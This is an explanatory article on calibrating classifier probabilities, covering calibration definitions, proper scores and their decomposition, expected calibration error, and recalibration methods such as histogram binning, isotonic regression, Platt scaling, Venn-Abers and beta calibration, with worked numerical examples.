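# Calibrating and combining the probabilities of classifiers: beta calibration, other recalibration methods and forecast pooling

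## What does it mean for a classifier's probabilities to be calibrated?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail. Most classifiers also output a probability for each class, which is often more useful than the predicted class alone because a doctor, for example, would act differently on a probability of 55% than on one of 95%. A classifier is calibrated when these probabilities match how often the classes occur. Of all the cases given a probability of 0.8 for a class, 80% should belong to that class.

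Many classifiers are poorly calibrated. According to *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025), boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, tend to give probabilities too close to the middle, while naive Bayes classifiers (which treat every feature of a case as independent evidence) and modern neural networks tend to give probabilities too close to 0 and 1. However, neural networks trained in a single pass over a very large dataset are often well calibrated, according to *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025). Miscalibration returns when developers fine-tune them on a narrower task with repeated passes over the same data.

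Two families of methods improve classifiers' probabilities without changing the trained models. Recalibration passes a classifier's output through a function, the calibration map, fitted on held-out labelled data (the calibration set). Pooling combines the probabilities of several models into one. To judge whether either has helped, we need a precise definition of a good probability, and calibration is only part of that definition.

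The idea is much older than machine learning. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts look slightly low. But with only 15 forecasts, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. Similarly, a single dry day after a forecast of 80% does not show that the forecast was wrong.

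### The definition for two classes

Write S for the probability that the classifier outputs for one of the two classes (the "positive" class), and let Y be 1 if the case belongs to that class and 0 if it does not. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value s that it outputs,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024) illustrate calibration with credit default in *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough*. If a calibrated model outputs 0.8 for some borrowers, close to 80% of them should default.

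Calibration is defined over groups of cases and does not guarantee that a probability is right for any individual. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer-risk classifier that assigns 0.6 to a group of patients, exactly 60% of whom have cancer. The group could consist of one subgroup in which everybody has cancer and another in which only 20% do, and then 0.6 would be wrong for every patient. People often mistake a calibrated probability for the individual's true probability, an error the paper traces through the literature.

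A weaker condition, often mistaken for calibration, requires only that the average forecast equal the base rate, the overall share of positive cases. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, call it global balance, and *Calibration*, a review for medical researchers, treats it as the first and least demanding of four levels. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, call such forecasts "adjusted" and complain that some authors describe a classifier as calibrated when it is only adjusted. In their example, a model gives 0.9 to four cases, of which three are positive, and 0.3 to four others, of which two are positive. The average forecast is 0.6 and the base rate is 5/8, or 0.625, so adding 0.025 to every forecast makes the two equal. The forecasts are then 0.925 and 0.325, but calibration would require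 0.75 and 0.50, the shares of positive cases in the two groups.

Every calibrated classifier is balanced, then, and plenty of balanced ones are badly calibrated.

A calibrated classifier can still be useless. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients and a classifier outputs 0.1 for every patient. It is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the cases that received 0.1 are positive, but it doesn't help decide whom to treat. A good classifier must also separate the cases, giving high probabilities to some and low ones to others. The scores below reward both calibration and separation.

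### More than two classes

With three or more classes the output is a list of probabilities, and people mean at least three different things by calling it calibrated.

Full calibration applies to all the class probabilities together. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate it with Fisher's iris flowers. Among all flowers given probabilities of 70% setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica, the three species should occur in exactly those proportions. This is hard to check, because few flowers receive any particular combination. Classwise calibration applies to each class separately, so 70% of the flowers given a 70% probability of setosa should be setosa, whatever probabilities the model gave the other two species. Top-class calibration (also called "confidence" or "top-label" calibration) requires only that the class with the highest probability be correct as often as that probability implies.

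Full calibration implies the other two. One might expect classwise calibration to imply top-class calibration too, and Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, rank them in that order in a theorem. A counterexample in the survey by Silva Filho and colleagues shows that this is wrong. It has 40 cases in four groups of ten:

| Probabilities for classes 1, 2, 3 | Actual counts in classes 1, 2, 3 |
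|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

The probabilities are calibrated for each class separately. For example, 20 cases, in the second and third groups, received 0.4 for class 1, and 3 + 5 = 8 of them belong to it. But the probabilities are not top-class calibrated. The highest probability is 0.4 in the first two groups, where the top class is right in 4 + 3 = 7 of 20 cases, or 35%. The third group's excess of class 1 cases no longer offsets the second group's shortfall, because 0.4 is not the highest probability in the third group.

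A worse weakness of top-class calibration in practice is that it ignores every probability except the largest. Gruber and Buettner point to medicine, where a modest probability of an aggressive cancer can call for action even when a harmless diagnosis is more likely.

### Scores that reward the true probability

Two measures dominate the evaluation of probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over cases. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the class that occurred, again averaged: 0.22 if the event happens after a forecast of 0.8, and 1.61 if it does not. Lower is better for both. (With many classes, authors usually sum the squared differences over all classes. Applied to two classes that gives exactly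 twice the figure used here, so published Brier scores can differ by a factor of two for no deeper reason.)

Both are proper scores, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true probability. If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the proof takes a line for each:

Expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Slope of the expected log loss as p rises = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

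In the first line, p appears only in the squared term, which is smallest when p = q. In the second, the slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = q. If the true probability is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected Brier score of 0.16 and an expected log loss of 0.50, while reporting 0.95 gives 0.1825 and 0.64.

Some simple scores, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, lack this property. If the true probability is 0.8, a forecast of p has an expected loss of 0.8 − 0.6p, which is lowest at p = 1. Training or choosing models by that score would therefore produce overconfident ones.

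The two proper scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors. The Brier score of a single forecast never exceeds 1, but the log loss has no upper limit. If a forecaster gives probability zero to an outcome that then happens even once, the average log loss is infinite.

### Expected calibration error

Neither score measures calibration alone. The usual measure of calibration alone is the expected calibration error (ECE). A classifier with continuous output hardly ever produces the same number twice, so there is no group of cases with exactly S = 0.8137 whose outcomes one could count. To compute ECE, one instead sorts the forecasts into bins and finds the gap between the average forecast and the share of positive cases in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

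Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 cases and five bins of equal width.

| Forecasts between | Cases | Average forecast | Share positive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 and 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The ECE is (11 × 0.08 + 7 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.24 + 7 × 0.48 + 2 × 0.05) / 30, or about 0.19. More than half of it comes from the seven cases in the fourth bin. The 30 cases belong to three classes. In the table, the first class is positive and the other two are combined as negative. Binning the highest probability of each case instead, and counting how often the top class is right, gives an ECE of 0.21 for the same forecasts. Machine-learning papers usually report this top-class version.

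ECE has several defects. Its value depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall. Errors inside a bin can also cancel. If half the cases in a bin received 0.65 and 75% of them are positive, while the other half received 0.75 and 65% of them are positive, the gap is zero although both forecasts are off. A constant forecast of the base rate also gets a perfect ECE of zero. Small test sets inflate ECE because chance creates gaps in sparse bins. Gruber and Buettner show that this distortion changes fastest with sample size for models that are already well calibrated, which makes ECE a poor way to rank recalibration methods.

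### Splitting a proper score into its parts

A proper score has none of these bins, and its expected value contains the calibration error as one of its parts. To see this, give every case three numbers. S is the forecast. C is the share of positive cases among all cases with the same forecast. Q is the true probability given everything that the features of the case reveal. The expected Brier score is then

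E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)],

where E stands for the average over all cases.

By the earlier identity, the expected score of a forecast S for a case with true probability Q is (S − Q)² + Q(1 − Q). Since S − Q = (S − C) + (C − Q), expanding (S − Q)² gives (S − C)² + (C − Q)² and the cross term 2(S − C)(C − Q). Among cases that share a forecast, S − C is constant and C − Q averages to zero, because C is the average of Q in that group. The cross term therefore averages to zero, leaving the two squares.

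The first part of the score is the calibration loss, the gap between forecasts and the class frequencies among the cases that receive them. The second is the grouping loss, which arises when cases with different true probabilities get the same forecast. It measures the information in the features that the classifier's output discards. The third is the irreducible uncertainty, which would remain even for someone who knew Q exactly. The last two add up to the refinement loss, which remains after perfect recalibration.

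Meteorologists worked out a version of this decomposition for the Brier score in the 1960s and 1970s. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to other proper scores and any number of classes, and Kull and Flach later separated the grouping loss from the irreducible loss. The log loss has the same three parts, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared differences.

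Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common kinds of case. The true probability is 0.9 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second, and the features show which kind a case is. The classifier ignores the features and outputs 0.5 for everything. Half of all cases are positive, so C is 0.5 and the calibration loss is 0. Every true probability is 0.4 away from 0.5, so the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The irreducible loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both kinds. These add up to 0.25, the Brier score of a forecast that is always 0.5.

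It helps to put two other classifiers next to this one, facing the same cases.

| Forecasts for the two kinds | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Only the second of the three classifiers is miscalibrated, yet it beats the calibrated constant forecast by a wide margin. The constant forecast has a log loss of 0.693, of which 0.368 is grouping loss and 0.325 is irreducible loss.

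"Irreducible" means irreducible with the existing features. Reworking those features cannot lower the 0.09, but a new blood test or an extra sensor may split the 0.9 group into cases at 0.99 and cases at 0.81, which would make some of the 0.09 avoidable.

### What recalibration can and cannot fix

A calibration map uses only the forecast S, so it gives any two cases with the same S the same new probability. The best possible map replaces each S with the corresponding C, which removes the calibration loss entirely and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. Berta and colleagues prove this for every proper score and use it to define the calibration loss as the classifier's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any map could achieve.

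In the table, a map that sends 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the second classifier's Brier score from 0.13 to 0.09. No map improves the constant classifier, because any function of 0.5 still gives everybody the same number, and 0.5 is already the best such number. Reducing its grouping loss requires a different classifier, or a second model whose outputs contain the missing information. Pooling uses this additional information, although an average of calibrated forecasts is generally no longer calibrated.

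All of this applies to the best possible map, but a real one can add to the grouping loss by giving the same output to scores that used to differ. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, found a drastic case while re-examining an earlier comparison of recalibration methods for image classifiers. Histogram binning had done best on calibration error, so anyone choosing by that measure alone would have picked it. The method sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin. Here it was applied to each class separately, without rescaling the results to sum to one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it cut the average calibration loss of seven classifiers from 0.00063 to 0.00009. But their Brier score, averaged over classes, worsened from 0.0078 to 0.0183, and their accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. On the 100-class version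 of the dataset, accuracy fell from about 78% to 48%.

Strictly increasing recalibration maps cannot change the refinement loss, at least with two classes, because they keep different scores different and in the same order.

### Thresholds and costs

Calibration matters in practice mostly for decisions where the two kinds of error have unequal costs. Suppose a false positive costs four times as much as a false negative. For a case with probability p of being positive, predicting positive has an expected cost of 4(1 − p) and predicting negative has an expected cost of p, so predicting positive is better once p exceeds 4/5. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two costs. This is a special case of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost. If the costs change,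 the threshold changes too, but the model doesn't need retraining.

This works only if a fraction p of the cases given probability p are positive. Suppose an overconfident classifier outputs 0.85 for a group of cases of which 70% are positive. The rule labels them all positive, at an average cost of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 per case, when labelling them negative would have cost only 0.7.

People can act on calibrated forecasts as if they were the true probabilities. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives the example of a predictor whose forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to actual frequencies of 0.2 and 0.8. Replacing the forecasts with those frequencies calibrates the predictor. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains that, whatever the loss function, no other way of turning calibrated forecasts into actions has a lower expected loss than treating them as true probabilities.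 This matters when the people who build a model don't know who will use it or how harmful the users' mistakes will be.

Even when a user turns the forecasts into actions in the best possible way, better forecasts can reduce the cost further. In the earlier example with two kinds of case, at 0.9 and 0.1, and four-to-one costs, the constant forecast of 0.5 lies below the threshold. The user therefore calls everything negative, at an average cost of 0.5 per case. Someone with the true probabilities calls the first kind positive and the second negative, which lowers the average cost to 0.25. The difference is the decision cost of the grouping loss, and moving the threshold cannot recover it.

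Instead of recalibrating the scores, users who care about a single decision can shift the threshold to the score at which the actual frequency reaches 0.8. Perez-Lebel and colleagues, in the 2025 paper on decisions, prove that this works as well as recalibrating, provided that the actual frequency never falls as the score rises. It saves no effort, however, because finding that score requires an estimate of C from held-out cases, as does every recalibration method.

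## How do the standard recalibration methods work?

All the standard methods follow the same procedure. The developers freeze the trained classifier, run it on the calibration set and get a list of scores s₁, …, sₙ with outcomes y₁, …, yₙ. Then they pick a family of functions and choose the member g with the smallest average loss on that list:

minimise (1/n) × Σ loss(g(sᵢ), yᵢ).

The procedure then replaces every new score s with g(s). It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works when the owner won't share the model's internals.

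The calibration cases must be new to the classifier because its scores separate the classes better on its training data than on new data. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) describe the extreme case in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, where boosted trees can rank every negative training case below every positive one. A flexible map fitted to those scores would send all scores below some point to 0 and all scores above it to 1.

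Holding cases out leaves fewer for training. Cross-validation avoids most of that loss by splitting the data into three parts, training three models that each omit one part, and using each model to score the part it omitted. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana then fit one map to all the scores together. Silva Filho and colleagues describe another version, which keeps all three models, each with its own map, and averages their outputs.

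The choice of family matters most when the calibration set is small, as it usually is. A rigid family may be unable to correct the errors that the classifier makes, and a flexible one may fit accidents of the sample. Six cases are enough to show what each method does:

| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Histogram binning

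Histogram binning, the method that lowered accuracy in Resin's comparison, is the simplest. If bin m holds n_m calibration cases, of which k_m are positive, then

g(s) = k_m / n_m for every s in bin m.

With two bins split at 0.5, the six cases give 1/3 for every score in the lower bin and 2/3 for every score in the upper bin.

Bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of cases. Equal widths work badly when most scores are near 0, because the upper bins then hold hardly any cases. An empty bin has no share of positives, so the software for *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods, uses the overall share instead.

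The number of bins involves a trade-off that a short calculation makes visible. Suppose that the true frequencies of N calibration cases spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that B bins hold N/B cases each. Two errors raise the Brier score above what the best possible map would reach. Each bin gives one number to cases whose true frequencies differ, which adds about 1/(12B²), the variance of an even spread of width 1/B. The observed share in each bin also differs from the true share by chance, which adds about B/(6N). For 1,000 cases:

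| Bins | Cases per bin | Added by merging | Added by chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.0033 | 0.0008 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.0002 | 0.0033 | 0.0035 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.0000 | 0.0083 | 0.0084 |

The total is smallest when B is the cube root of N, so the best number of bins is about ten for 1,000 cases and only about twenty for 8,000. Even with the best B, binning adds 0.0025 to the loss here, so it makes a classifier worse if the classifier's calibration loss was smaller than that.

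Histogram binning has one parameter per bin, and it overfits when there are too many bins for the data. It does not preserve the ranking of the cases, because all cases in a bin get the same probability and, by chance, a higher bin can get a lower probability than the bin below it.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression replaces the fixed bins with bins that depend on the labels. Among all functions that never decrease, it finds the one that fits the calibration set best. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does this by repeated merging. On the six cases it goes as follows:

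1. Sort the cases by score, which gives the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Treat each case as a block whose value is its label.
2. Look for a block with a higher value than the block to its right. There is one, the third case (1) followed by the fourth (0).
3. Merge the two and give the merged block their average, 0.5.
4. Check again. The block values are now 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, which never fall, so the algorithm stops.

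The fitted values for the six cases are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. If a merged value is lower than the one before it, the merging continues. With the labels 0, 1, 1, 0, the last two cases merge to 0.5, which is below the 1 before them, so the last three cases merge to 2/3.

To see why averaging is right, call the new values of the third and fourth cases a and b. Their squared error is (1 − a)² + b². Unconstrained, the best choice is a = 1 and b = 0, but a may not exceed b, so the best allowed choice is a = b = 0.5, the mean of the two labels. Gokcesu and Gokcesu (2021), in *Efficient, Anytime Algorithms for Calibration with Isotonic Regression under Strictly Convex Losses*, prove that, in general, the best non-decreasing map is a unique staircase in which each step is the mean of the labels on it. The same staircase minimises the log loss on the calibration set, because the mean of a group of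 labels is the best single forecast for the group under either loss.

A graph also shows the solution. If we plot the running count of positives against the number of cases, from the lowest score upwards, the counts are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3. A string pulled tight underneath the points, from the first to the last, has slopes of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which are the solution.

The steps at the two ends can make the log loss infinite. The map starts at 0 unless the lowest-scoring calibration case is positive, and it ends at 1 unless the highest-scoring one is negative. In the example, any new case with a score of 0.7 or more gets probability 1, so a single negative among such cases makes the average log loss infinite. This becomes almost certain with enough new cases. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, trained six kinds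 of classifier on 4,000 census records to predict high incomes, calibrated each on another 1,000, and tested on the remaining 43,842. Isotonic regression had an infinite log loss for all six.

The usual fix is to clip the output to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999. But the limit is arbitrary, and it determines the log loss of each mistake at the extremes, which is 6.9 with a limit of 0.001 and 13.8 with a limit of one in a million. A reviewer of the paper by Vovk and colleagues suggested a neater fix, adding two invented cases to the calibration set, a positive one below all the scores and a negative one above them. In the example, the labels become 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the six real cases get probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 2/3.

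Isotonic regression has no fixed number of parameters. The number of steps depends on the data and can be as large as the number of distinct scores. The map never reverses the order of two cases, but it ties all the cases on a step. A variant, centred isotonic regression, removes most ties by placing each step's value at the average score of its cases and drawing straight lines between these points. Isotonic regression overfits small calibration sets, since a step may be based on two or three cases. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that it needed about 2,000 calibration cases to match a two-parameter curve.

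### Platt scaling

That curve comes from John Platt, who proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines. These classifiers output a signed distance from a boundary instead of a probability. Platt scaling, also called logistic calibration, turns a score x into

g(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αx + β))).

This is ordinary logistic regression with the score as its only input. The slope α sets how steeply the probability rises, and β shifts the curve sideways.

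The formula follows from a simple model of the scores. Suppose that the positive cases have normally distributed scores with mean m₊, that the negative cases have normally distributed scores with mean m₋, and that both have the same variance v. Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the two classes. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a positive case at score x are

ln(π₊/π₋) − (x − m₊)²/(2v) + (x − m₋)²/(2v).

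Both squares contain x²/(2v), with opposite signs, so these terms cancel and leave a straight line in x:

((m₊ − m₋)/v) × x + ln(π₊/π₋) + (m₋² − m₊²)/(2v).

The coefficient of x is α and the rest is β. Suppose the two classes are equally common and x is the classifier's own log-odds, with a mean of 2 in one class and −2 in the other. If the variance is 4, α = 1 and β = 0, so the classifier is already calibrated. If the variance is 8, α = 0.5, so the classifier is overconfident and a predicted probability of 0.9 should be 0.75.

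Real scores are rarely normally distributed, but the method doesn't require them to be. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* that many other pairs of distributions also lead to a straight line.

People usually choose α and β to minimise the log loss on the calibration set, rather than computing them from means and variances. Every local minimum of this loss is also a global minimum. For the six cases, with the scores converted to log-odds, the best fit is α ≈ 1.5 and β = 0. The map turns 0.6 into 0.65 and 0.9 into 0.965. Because it never reaches 1, a negative case with a score of 0.9 would have a large but finite log loss of 3.3.

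A slope of 1.5 is a bold conclusion from six cases. If every positive had scored above every negative, the best slope would even have been infinite. Platt therefore replaced the labels 1 and 0 with softer targets,

(k₊ + 1)/(k₊ + 2) for positive cases and 1/(k₋ + 2) for negative ones,

where k₊ and k₋ are the numbers of positive and negative calibration cases. With three of each, the targets are 0.8 and 0.2, and the slope drops to about 0.63. With thousands of cases the targets are almost 1 and 0 and the correction disappears. Vovk and colleagues write that the outputs always stay between the two targets. This is not quite right, because the curve continues beyond the calibration scores: with the slope of 0.63, a new score of 0.99 becomes 0.95.

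When a classifier already outputs probabilities, it matters a good deal whether Platt's formula is applied to them directly, as in scikit-learn, or to their log-odds. On the log-odds scale, α = 1 and β = 0 leave every forecast unchanged, so a classifier that is already calibrated can stay as it is. No choice of α and β does this on the probability scale. For example, if a classifier is perfectly calibrated and its outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fit to the raw probabilities is α ≈ 5.2 and β ≈ −2.6. Recalibration then makes the classifier worse, because it confines every output to the range from 0.07 to 0.93. A forecast of 0.99 becomes 0.93, and one of 0.01 becomes 0.07. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach developed beta calibration partly to fix this problem.

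Platt scaling has two parameters, or one if β is fixed at 0, which gives temperature scaling. It preserves the ranking exactly whenever α is positive. It overfits less than the staircase methods, and its overfitting occurs mostly when the calibration set is tiny or the scores separate its classes perfectly. Underfitting is the more lasting problem because extra data does not fix it. Vovk and colleagues show that the scores of certain support vector machines bunch around −1 and 1 as the training set grows, whatever the true probabilities are. If those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best possible log loss is 0.50, but no curve of Platt's form gets below 0.56.

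### Quadratic scaling

The cancellation in Platt's derivation depends on equal variances. If the positive scores have variance v₊ and the negative ones v₋, the x² terms no longer cancel, and Berta and colleagues obtain a map with three parameters:

g(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(γx² + αx + β))), where γ = 1/(2v₋) − 1/(2v₊).

Here x is the log-odds of the classifier's output. The fit again minimises the log loss. Setting γ = 0 recovers Platt scaling on the log-odds.

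A parabola changes direction, so this map can reverse the ranking. If the two equally common classes from before have means of 2 and −2, and the positive scores have variance 8 and the negative ones variance 4, then γ = 0.0625, α = 0.75 and β ≈ −0.10. The curve reaches its lowest point at x = −6, a score of about 0.0025. The map changes that score to 0.09, but changes the lower score of 0.0003 to 0.11. The reversal is correct in this model because positive scores vary more, so a very low score is more likely to come from the positive class than a moderately low one. With real data, the reversal may be an accident of the fit, and then it does harm.

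The risk of overfitting is limited because there are only three parameters. It comes mainly from extreme scores, whose log-odds become much larger when squared. A classifier that outputs exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, which the software by Berta and colleagues caps at about 90, or 8,100 when squared. A few such cases can determine the value of γ.

### Venn-Abers predictors

Isotonic regression gives a single probability for each score, without showing how much it depends on one or two cases. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, proposed fitting it twice for each new case. ("Abers" comes from the initials of Ayer, Brunk, Ewing, Reid and Silverman, who published the underlying technique in 1955.) The method adds the new case's score to the calibration set with the label 0, fits isotonic regression, and takes the fitted value at that score as p₀. It then changes the added label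 to 1 and refits to get p₁.

Suppose the new score is 0.65, between the fourth and fifth cases. If the new case is labelled 0, the sequence is 0, 0, 1, 0, **0**, 1, 1, where bold marks the new case. The middle three cases merge, so p₀ = 1/3. If it is labelled 1, the sequence is 0, 0, 1, 0, **1**, 1, 1, and p₁ = 1. The wide gap between p₀ and p₁ shows that six cases are far too few. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the gap narrows rapidly as the calibration set grows.

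Most users need one probability. Vovk and Petej choose the p that minimises the worst-case regret, meaning the extra loss compared with the member of the pair that used the correct label. Under log loss, the regret is ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)) if the outcome is 0 and ln(p₁/p) if it is 1. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the worst case is smallest where they are equal:

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

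For the pair 1/3 and 1 this gives 1/(2/3 + 1) = 0.6. The corresponding formula for the Brier score, p₁ + p₀²/2 − p₁²/2, gives 0.56. The merged probability is never exactly 0 or 1, so its log loss is always finite. The six cases lead to quite different answers for two new scores:

| Method | New score 0.65 | New score 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression, straight lines between calibration scores | 0.75 | 1 |
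| Platt scaling on log-odds, plain labels | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds, softer targets | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Venn-Abers pair | 0.33 and 1 | 0.67 and 1 |
| Venn-Abers, merged for log loss | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The method is attractive because it guarantees, for calibration sets of any size, that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated. The proof starts by adding the new case, with its true label, to the calibration cases. If all the cases come independently from the same source, the new case is equally likely to be any of them. Isotonic regression gives each step the share of positives among the cases on it, including the new one. So when the new case lands on a step with the value 0.7, it is positive 70% of the time.

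The Venn-Abers guarantee applies only to the probability in the pair that was fitted with the true label, which nobody knows when the forecast is made. It does not cover the merged probability, as Vovk and colleagues acknowledge. It also holds only on average over the calibration sets that might have been drawn, not for any particular one. According to *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025), which extends the method to other losses, each of the two predictions is calibrated by itself only in large samples.

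Even a useless predictor can satisfy the guarantee, such as one that ignores the features and always outputs the pair k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k of the n known cases are positive. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). It no longer holds if the population drifts after calibration.

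The original method retrains the classifier twice for every new case, which is slow. Vovk and Petej tried training the classifier once and reusing the training data for calibration, but this can also break the guarantee. They constructed a classifier that recognises its training cases and gives every unseen case the same top score. Every new case then gets a pair of probabilities of about 2/3 and 1, although only half of all cases are positive. The 2015 version by Vovk and colleagues trains the classifier once and uses a separate calibration set, which is fast and keeps the guarantee.

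Each of the two fits in Venn-Abers prediction has one parameter per step, as in isotonic regression, and the data determine the number of steps. Neither p₀ nor p₁ falls as the score rises, so the merged probability keeps the order of the cases, apart from ties. The added case reduces overfitting by pulling the extreme steps away from 0 and 1, but it has less effect when the steps hold many cases.

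### Spline calibration

Both staircase methods jump at arbitrary places, and the logistic methods fix the shape of the curve in advance. A spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that join at points called knots, is a compromise between the two. Lucena (2018), in *Spline-Based Probability Calibration*, fits one by minimising the log loss plus a penalty for curvature:

−Σ [yᵢ ln g(sᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − g(sᵢ))] + (λ/2) ∫ g″(t)² dt.

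A large λ forces the curve towards a straight line, and a λ near 0 lets it fit the noise. Cross-validation within the calibration set determines λ. Lucena's algorithm uses about 200 knots, sampled from the scores, with one coefficient for each, but the penalty removes most of this flexibility.

The penalty discourages sharp bends, which is a problem for overconfident classifiers. If the true frequency changes a lot between scores of 0.99 and 0.9999, the curve has to bend sharply in that tiny interval. Lucena therefore stretches the ends of the scale first, using a rescaled version of the log-odds. With one setting, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 become 0.75, 0.87 and 1.00, so a gentler curve can fit. On the census data, this lowered the log loss of a calibrated naive Bayes classifier from 0.403 to 0.393, compared with 0.745 without any calibration.

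*Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) uses the running count of positives from the picture of isotonic regression. Dividing both axes by the number of cases gives h(t), the share of all cases that are positive and belong to the fraction t with the lowest scores. The slope of h at t is the probability of a positive at the score in that position. Isotonic regression gets the slope from a string pulled tight under the points. The spline method instead fits a cubic spline with few knots to the points by least squares and differentiates it, so that g(s) = h′(t) for the score s at position t. It can omit a curvature penalty because the running count is much smoother than the individual labels.

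Here the parameters are the heights of the curve at the knots, and with too many knots the curve fits the noise. Neither spline method is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of the scores, because neither requires the probability to rise with the score.

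## How does beta calibration work, and what can it correct?

Beta calibration fits a smooth curve with three parameters, one more than Platt scaling. The extra parameter lets it correct high and low scores by different amounts. The curve keeps the cases in their original order as long as two of the parameters stay positive. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach introduced the method in a machine-learning conference paper, *Beta calibration* (2017). Their longer journal article, *Beyond sigmoids* (2017), tested it on more kinds of classifier and added a statistical test.

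### Deriving the map

The derivation of Platt's formula started from normally distributed scores. But a normal distribution also covers numbers below 0 and above 1, so it is a strange model for scores that are themselves probabilities. The beta distribution covers only the range from 0 to 1. Its density is

p(s) = s^(α−1) × (1−s)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where α and β are positive and the constant B(α, β) makes the total probability 1. Raising α moves the scores up, and raising β moves them down.

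Suppose that the positive cases have beta-distributed scores with parameters α₁ and β₁, and the negative cases with α₀ and β₀. Dividing the first density by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a score s occurs among positives than among negatives:

LR(s) = e^c × s^a / (1−s)^b, where a = α₁ − α₀, b = β₀ − β₁ and c = ln(B(α₀, β₀) / B(α₁, β₁)).

If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes this ratio the odds of a positive, p/(1−p). Converting odds into a probability gives the calibration map:

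g(s) = 1 / (1 + (1−s)^b / (e^c × s^a)).

If the classes are not equally common, the odds also contain the factor π₊/π₋, which just adds ln(π₊/π₋) to c.

For example, if the positives have α₁ = 1.5 and β₁ = 1, and the negatives have α₀ = 1 and β₀ = 1.5, the densities are 1.5√s and 1.5√(1−s). At a score of 0.9 they are 1.42 and 0.47, a ratio of 3, so the calibrated probability is 0.75. These parameters give the map with a = b = 0.5 and c = 0.

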